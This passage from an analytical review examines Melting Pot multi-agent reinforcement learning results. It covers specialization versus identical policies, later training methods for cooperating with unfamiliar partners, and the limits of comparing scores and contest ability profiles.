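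The same ambiguity affects *Commons Harvest: Open*, where Leibo and colleagues intended the test to catch greed that is harmless in one player but ruinous when every player shares it. Prosocial OPRE's drop from 64.0 to 43.7 could come from agents that over-harvest slightly or from idle ones. If five of the 16 agents never ate, and copies of the others did as well as the original group, the average would be 64.0 × 11/16 = 44.0. That match may be a coincidence, and the score of each agent's copies would show which explanation is right.

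Scores can also rise when every player runs the same policy. In *Territory: Rooms*, prosocial OPRE scored 112.2 in self-play and 134.6 in universalization. This may be because an agent that attacks its neighbours can lower the score in every self-play episode, while its copies make up the whole group in only one universalization episode out of nine. The difference could also be due to chance, since it comes from a single training run.

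### What specialization gains and costs

A small model shows why groups specialize. Suppose eight agents share two jobs and each agent has one unit of time. An agent that spends a share *x* of its time on a job contributes *x*ᵖ to it, and the group earns the smaller of the two job totals.

If *p* = 1, specialization gains nothing. Four specialists in each job produce a total of 4 per job, and so do eight generalists who split their time evenly (8 × 0.5 = 4). If *p* = 2, because switching between jobs wastes time, the specialists still produce 4 per job, but the generalists produce only 8 × 0.25 = 2.

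| Group | Self-play, *p* = 1 | Self-play, *p* = 2 | Copies, *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists in each job | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Eight generalists who split their time | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With *p* = 2, self-play training favours specialists, who earn twice as much as generalists during training but nothing when every player runs the same specialist policy. Clean Up plausibly works like this, because an agent has to walk between the orchard and the river to change jobs. Metabolic Cycles plausibly does too, because an agent can hold only one molecule at a time.

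*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for teams that divide their effort among several tasks. Whether a team of different agents can outperform a team of identical ones depends on the curvature of the functions that turn their efforts into reward. For broad families of rewards, a simple convexity test gives the answer. In the model above, *x*² is convex and *x* is linear.

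The loss from using one policy can be extreme. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which *n* agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 1 only if the first half of the agents choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse. Agents with separate policies can earn 1 every time. If they all share one policy, the best they can do is to choose at random with equal odds, and they earn

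$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} = \frac{2}{2^n}$$

on average. With eight agents this is 1/128, or 0.8%. The result depends heavily on allowing only two exact arrangements. If any even split counted, eight agents choosing at random would succeed 70 times in 256, or 27% of the time. With two agents the example reduces to a game that rewards them for choosing differently, and *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that training separate policies can solve that game while training a shared one can't.

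### Identical agents can still divide the work

Those proofs concern agents that act once and see nothing that tells them apart. In Melting Pot, an episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, and the players can watch one another. *Parameter Sharing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that agents sharing one policy can still behave differently because they observe different things. A copy that sees several others running cycle A could switch to cycle B.

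Shared policies can also perform very well. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared shared and separate networks on ten maps from a StarCraft benchmark, with six runs each. Agents that shared one network had a higher median win rate on every map, and on one map they won 90.6% of games compared with 13.0% for agents with separate networks. Part of the advantage probably comes from faster learning, since every agent's experience trains the same network. According to the 2017 work, sharing speeds up learning by a factor of nearly the number of agents.

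The scores in Metabolic Cycles therefore show only that the policies these eight agents learned, each with its own network and always the same seven partners, can't fill both jobs. Eight identical agents wouldn't necessarily fail there. A policy shared by all eight players from the start of training might earn less than OPRE's 237.9 in self-play but far more than the 1.5 earned by copies of one policy. Neither baseline report includes that experiment.

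Where specialization matters most, Leibo and colleagues recommend redundancy, so that several agents can do each job.

### Copies in the 2022 tests

Agapiou and colleagues (2022) define only resident and visitor scenarios, with no universalization test. Copies of an agent can still meet, because each focal slot is again filled by an independent draw. If six focal slots draw from eight agents, at least one agent appears more than once in about 92% of episodes. The same agent fills all six slots in only one of every 32,768 episodes on average.

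How much this penalizes specialists depends on how many agents can do the scarce job. In one scenario of the 2022 game *Two Metabolic Cycles*, four focal players join four bots that all run the blue cycle, so the focal players have to run the green cycle. If a share *q* of the population can run the green cycle, the chance that none of the four focal players can is (1 − *q*)⁴.

| Agents out of eight that can run the green cycle | Episodes without one |
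|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 2 | 32% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 8 | 0% |

An evenly split population of specialists would fail for this reason in only 6% of episodes, so its score would be hard to tell from a generalist population's. Running copies of each saved agent on the substrate would show which kind of population it is, without any new bots.

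## Have later training methods done better with unfamiliar partners?

Several later methods have beaten their baselines in individual games, but no published method appears to have closed the gap across the whole suite. Most of these later methods target the problem described above, that self-play gives agents little practice with partners that behave differently from them. They either train agents with more varied partners or help them work out what an unfamiliar partner is doing.

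### Partners with different rewards

One way to get varied partners is to train each of them on a different reward. Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tried this on four games from the 2022 release. Social value orientation (SVO) is a term from psychology for how people weigh their own gains against other people's. For an agent, it becomes an angle θ in the reward:

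$$\tilde r_i = r_i \cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the agent's own reward and r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the other players. An agent at 0° is selfish. At 60°, it weights its own reward by 0.5 and the others' average by 0.87. At −15°, it is competitive and loses about a quarter of a point for each point of the others' average reward. In a two-player game, 45° gives the baseline reports' prosocial reward, apart from a constant factor.

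Madhushani and colleagues first trained a group of bots at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, using the same type of agent as ACB. They added a fifth bot at 90° for Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward the player who eats them and others reward everybody else. In each training episode, a bot was equally likely to play with copies of itself or with the other bots, because Melting Pot's random draws can pair an agent with a copy of itself at test time.

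They then froze the bots and trained a new selfish agent, which they call a *best response*, with them. The bots and the best response each trained for a billion frames. They then scored the best response on the official scenarios, which use bots it had never trained with.

For comparison, they trained ordinary selfish agents and best responses to a group of selfish bots. They also used *fictitious co-play* (FCP), which adds early and half-trained copies of the bots to the pool of partners, so the learner meets weak partners as well as skilled ones. The table gives performance scores, with the average over the four games in the last column. The first three games are the two-player Repeated versions.

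| Agent | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Externality Mushrooms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 | 0.75 |
| Best response to selfish bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 | 0.75 |
| FCP with selfish bots | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 | 0.80 |
| Best response to SVO bots | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 | 0.73 |
| FCP with SVO bots | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 | 0.74 |
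| Exploiter | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.96 |

The best response to SVO bots beat the selfish agents only in Stag Hunt, where it closed about a fifth of the gap between their score and the exploiter's. It scored slightly lower than the selfish agents in the other three games. FCP with selfish bots had the highest average score. Most of its lead came from Externality Mushrooms, where training with clumsy partners seems to have helped more than training with partners that had unusual motives.

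Madhushani and colleagues point out that at least one type of best response beat the selfish agents in every game, but the winning type changed from game to game, and a researcher would need the test scores to know which one to pick. Each score is an average over three training runs, and the table has no measure of spread, so gaps of 0.02 or 0.03 may be due to chance.

### Do the agents adjust to their partners?

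In two of the three matrix games, the best response to SVO bots did adapt to its partner. Madhushani and colleagues counted an agent as cooperating in an encounter if it held more cooperative resources than defecting ones. For each test bot, they then compared the cooperation rates of the bot and the agent.

In Stag Hunt, all the selfish bots had learned to collect hare, so agents trained with them collected hare whatever their partner did. Agents trained with SVO bots tended to collect stag with stag players and hare with hare players. In Chicken, it is best to back down against an aggressive partner and be aggressive against one that backs down. Agents trained with SVO bots learned to do this, while those trained with selfish bots mixed both choices regardless of their partner.

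Adjusting to partners did not always raise scores, though Madhushani and colleagues suggest that it explains the better results with new partners. In Chicken, the agents that adjusted scored lower than the ones that didn't (0.696 against 0.745), partly because their responses suited fully aggressive and fully passive bots but worked less well with bots that backed down about 40% of the time.

Even in Stag Hunt, agents adjusted imperfectly and occasionally brought stag to a committed hare player. Madhushani and colleagues write that this earns the same as bringing hare, but under the payoffs they list, bringing stag earns 0, while bringing hare earns 2.

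In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every type of best response defected with every partner. The SVO bots had learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, and defecting earns more against both. Their variety therefore gave the learner no reason to treat partners differently.

The test partners were less simple, and six of the ten respond to what the focal player does. For example, a tit-for-tat bot copies its partner's last choice. Over ten encounters with that bot, a player who always cooperates earns 10 × 3 = 30, while one who always defects earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A diverse training pool can therefore still lack the kind of partner that makes cooperation worthwhile.

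### Storing old partners and modelling new ones

Like FCP, ranked policy memory (*RPM*) trains agents with partners of different skill levels. During training, it saves copies of the agents' policies and sorts them into slots by the group's return at the time. Before each episode, it picks a random slot for each player, then a random saved policy from that slot.

The slots prevent one stage of training from dominating. Suppose 900 of 1,000 saved copies come from the final stage, when the group was earning its best return. A random pick from the whole store would be one of these late copies 90% of the time. If the store has ten slots and the late copies all fall into one, that share drops to 10%.

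*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar store of policies with an explicit model of the other players. Its method, MRDG, trains a single agent and records what the agent's co-players observed and did.

At each step, the agent searches the record for the situations most similar to its current view. For each co-player, it guesses that the player would take the most common action in those situations. A small network, called a *hypernetwork*, uses these guesses to produce the weights of the first two layers of the agent's policy. The agent can therefore change its policy during an episode, while the baseline agents can adapt only through their LSTM's memory.

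Wang and colleagues trained MRDG on Melting Pot games four times, using a different random seed and 500 million frames each time. They compared it with RPM and with CSP and ODITS, two methods for teaming up with unfamiliar partners. The table gives average returns and standard deviations.

| Game | MRDG | RPM | CSP | ODITS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 34 ± 7 | 27 ± 5 | 26 ± 3 | 20 ± 8 |
| Clean Up | 233 ± 29 | 152 ± 43 | 87 ± 55 | 18 ± 31 |
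| Pure Coordination | 0.75 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.13 | 0.18 ± 0.15 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12.3 ± 0.56 | 9.8 ± 1.37 | 6.1 ± 0.78 | 5.6 ± 2.07 |
| Rationalizable Coordination | 2.06 ± 0.25 | 1.65 ± 0.38 | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 0.17 ± 0.05 |
| Stag Hunt | 14.6 ± 1.3 | 13.7 ± 2.2 | 2.6 ± 4.3 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |

MRDG had the highest average in all six games, but its lead over RPM was sometimes small. In Stag Hunt the gap was less than one standard deviation. RPM's strong second place suggests that a store of varied partners provides much of the benefit.

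Wang and colleagues also removed parts of MRDG one at a time. Removing the policy store cut its return by 46% in Stag Hunt, from 14.6 to 7.9, but by only 17% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 12.3 to 10.2. This fits Madhushani and colleagues' finding that varied partners helped in Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Removing the hypernetwork lowered the return most in both games. However, every reduced version of MRDG scored lower in Stag Hunt than RPM, which has none of MRDG's extra parts, so the experiment shows which parts MRDG depends on but not that a good method needs them.

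The comparison includes no exploiter and none of the baseline algorithms, so the returns are hard to judge in absolute terms. In Pure Coordination, a full match earns 1 point, so MRDG's 0.75 is less than one match per episode. In 2021, a lone A3C agent among seven strangers earned between 1.1 and 2.7 in this game. The two results may come from different scenarios and rules, but MRDG's winning score could still be poor.

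It is also unclear whether MRDG was tested on games it had trained on. In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe training on six games and testing on one scenario from each, but in the appendix they describe training on five of the games and testing on the sixth. The second design departs from the official protocol of Agapiou and colleagues, in which only the other players are new. An agent in an unfamiliar game might fail because it doesn't know the rules, even if it would cooperate well once it learned them.

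### Inferring what a hidden partner is doing

Melting Pot players see only part of the map, so their partners are often out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents PIP, a method designed for this situation. The paper tests PIP on Coop Mining, a Melting Pot game in which players mine ore and benefit from mining together.

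PIP extends GAMMA, an earlier method that generates artificial training partners. Yang and colleagues trained 24 policies, paired each with every policy, including itself, and recorded 2,304 episodes. They then trained a generative model to compress a recorded player's behaviour into 16 numbers and to turn those numbers back into a player that behaves the same way. New combinations of the 16 numbers produce new partners, including some that behave unlike any of the original 24.

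A limited view causes problems for this model because two players with different habits can look alike if the important moments happen out of view. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a "teacher" model that receives both players' views, then trained a "student" model that receives only one player's view to produce the same 16 numbers as the teacher.

The agent also learns to predict its partner. One part of its network estimates the partner's position now and up to 20 steps ahead, and another predicts the partner's next actions. Training compares these predictions with the partner's true position and actions, but the agent never receives those as input and acts only on its own view. OPRE's critic similarly uses information about co-players only during training.

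Yang and colleagues tested PIP with three official bots it had not trained with, of which one cooperates, one defects and one does both. PIP averaged 213.5 over 300 episodes, compared with 171.3 for GAMMA and 153.1 for GOAT, a variant that searches for difficult artificial partners.

PIP's lead over GAMMA is about 25%, or more than three standard errors. But the standard error measures variation between test episodes, not between training runs. The average over three different bots could also hide a failure with one of them, such as letting the defector take advantage of the agent.

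The clearest evidence for how PIP works comes from another game, a cooking task called Burrito. Yang and colleagues switched off the agent's predictions about its partner and changed nothing else. The agent lost the most reward with the partners that were out of sight most often, as expected if the predictions were making up for what it couldn't see.

### Opponent shaping in Commons Harvest

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the later result that is easiest to compare with the 2022 baselines. Its method, Advantage Alignment, uses *opponent shaping*, in which an agent learns to account for how its actions will influence what other agents do. The method makes an agent more likely to choose actions that benefit another player if their interaction has gone well for the agent so far. Neither purely selfish nor purely prosocial training directly rewards this form of reciprocity.

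The best Advantage Alignment agent scored 1.63 in the official scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open, on a scale where the random agent scores 0 and the exploiter scores 1. In these scenarios, five copies of the trained agent played with two bots that over-harvest. The agent clearly outscored ACB, V-MPO, OPRE and the prosocial variants of ACB and OPRE. It also beat PPO agents trained on their own reward and PPO agents trained on the group's total reward.

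The selfish exploiter is a weak upper bound in this game, as the 2021 results showed, so a score of 1.63 doesn't mean the agent far surpassed the best possible play. The score also depends on the gap between the two reference agents' returns. If the random agent earned 5, a score of 1.63 would mean a return of 21.3 if the exploiter earned 15, but only about 8.3 if it earned 7.

The Advantage Alignment agent also used a transformer with a memory of 30 steps, while the 2022 baselines used an LSTM, so some of its lead may come from the network. The test had only one arrangement, with the trained agents in the majority. The result is good evidence that a group of these agents can protect a shared resource from a few strangers, but the agents weren't tested on whether one of them could join a group of strangers.

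### Why few of these results are comparable with the baselines

Later results can be compared fairly with the 2021 or 2022 baselines only if both use the same rules, number of players, bots and scoring scale. The table lists what each later work used.

| Work | Games | Co-players in the test | Points of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhushani and colleagues | 4 | Official bots | Random agent, exploiter, new selfish agents |
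| *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* | 1 | Official bots | Random agent, exploiter, 2022 baselines |
| Wang and colleagues | 6 | One official scenario per game | RPM, CSP, ODITS |
| Yang and colleagues | 1, with two players | Three official bots | GAMMA, GOAT |
| *CoDreamer* | 4 | The agents' training partners | Independent PPO |

None of them covers more than six of the suite's more than 50 games.

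*CoDreamer* reports only self-play scores. It also compares its agents with PPO after just 500,000 training steps, 1/2,000 of the number used in the baseline reports. That was too little data for PPO to learn to interpret the images well, so CoDreamer's lead is mainly evidence that its agents learn faster.

Resident mode is meant to measure how a group that trained together copes with a few newcomers. With only two players in Coop Mining, the focal agent's one partner is always a stranger, so the test can't measure this.

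A paper that uses the term "held-out" may not be testing unfamiliar co-players. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, Hong (2026) trained a single policy to play many video-game characters, each from a written description of its personality. Hong trained on ten descriptions and held out two, on three Melting Pot games (Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Open and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma). The main test was whether a second network could identify which description had produced a recording.

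Across all 12 descriptions, the network's first guess was right about 28% to 41% of the time, or 3.4 to 4.9 times as often as chance. It was never right on the two held-out descriptions. These numbers measure how recognizable the characters are, and a recognizable character could still do badly with every partner.

Madhushani and colleagues used unmodified 2022 games, the official bots and the same scoring formula as the 2022 baselines, so the two sets of results are nearly comparable. But scores under that formula depend on which agents are in the comparison, so a score of 0.85 in their table can correspond to a different return than 0.85 in the 2022 report.

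### Does a high score mean an agent can cooperate?

The 2023 contest scored entries from 23 teams on the same 51 held-out scenarios, and the winning entry used a hand-written policy for each game. Tešić and colleagues analysed the 26 final entries and found an average score of about 1.2, where 1 is the best 2022 baseline. A few scenarios with weak baselines can produce very high scores and pull up the average, so a typical entry may not have beaten the baselines in most scenarios.

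Tešić and colleagues asked what those scores say about cooperation. Their model gives each entry a *base chance* ρ, which describes how well it does when a scenario demands no particular cooperative ability. It also gives the entry a value θ for each of seven abilities, including reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions. The score that the model expects on a scenario is the product of seven factors:

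$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \lambda_j, \qquad \lambda_j = \begin{cases} \theta_j & \text{if the scenario demands ability } j \\ \rho & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because the model multiplies the factors, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

The leading entries had higher base chances, while some weaker entries had higher values for reciprocity and convention following. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the leading entries may have gained much of their advantage in scenarios that don't reward cooperation. Another possible explanation they give is that these entries were more competent in general.

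The higher ability values of low-scoring entries are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.97 and a reciprocity value of 0.5, and entry B has a base chance of 0.90 and a reciprocity value of 0.8.

| Scenario | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperative demands | 0.97⁷ ≈ 0.81 | 0.90⁷ ≈ 0.48 |
| Demands reciprocity | 0.97⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.42 | 0.90⁶ × 0.8 ≈ 0.43 |

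The two entries do almost equally well in scenarios that demand reciprocity. B's reciprocity value is much higher only because the model predicts low scores for B everywhere before taking reciprocity into account. A generally weak entry can therefore appear better at reciprocity than a strong one without earning more from reciprocal partners.

The labels have other problems. The contest organizers had labeled each scenario for 16 demands, but three of these duplicated others. Six more were not associated with lower scores among the leading entries, so Tešić and colleagues left them out. If a scenario that supposedly demands an ability is no harder than the rest, either the entries already had that ability or the label doesn't describe what the scenario requires. Tešić and colleagues also did not draw ability profiles for the entries whose scores the labels predicted poorly.

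A high score or a high value in one of these profiles is therefore weak evidence of cooperative ability on its own, because both are based on the focal players' returns. An agent could do well in a scenario labelled "reciprocity" by collecting resources faster than its partner. To find out whether it reciprocated, researchers would have to look at what it did after its partner cooperated or defected. Madhushani and colleagues did this when they compared their agents' choices with those of each test bot.
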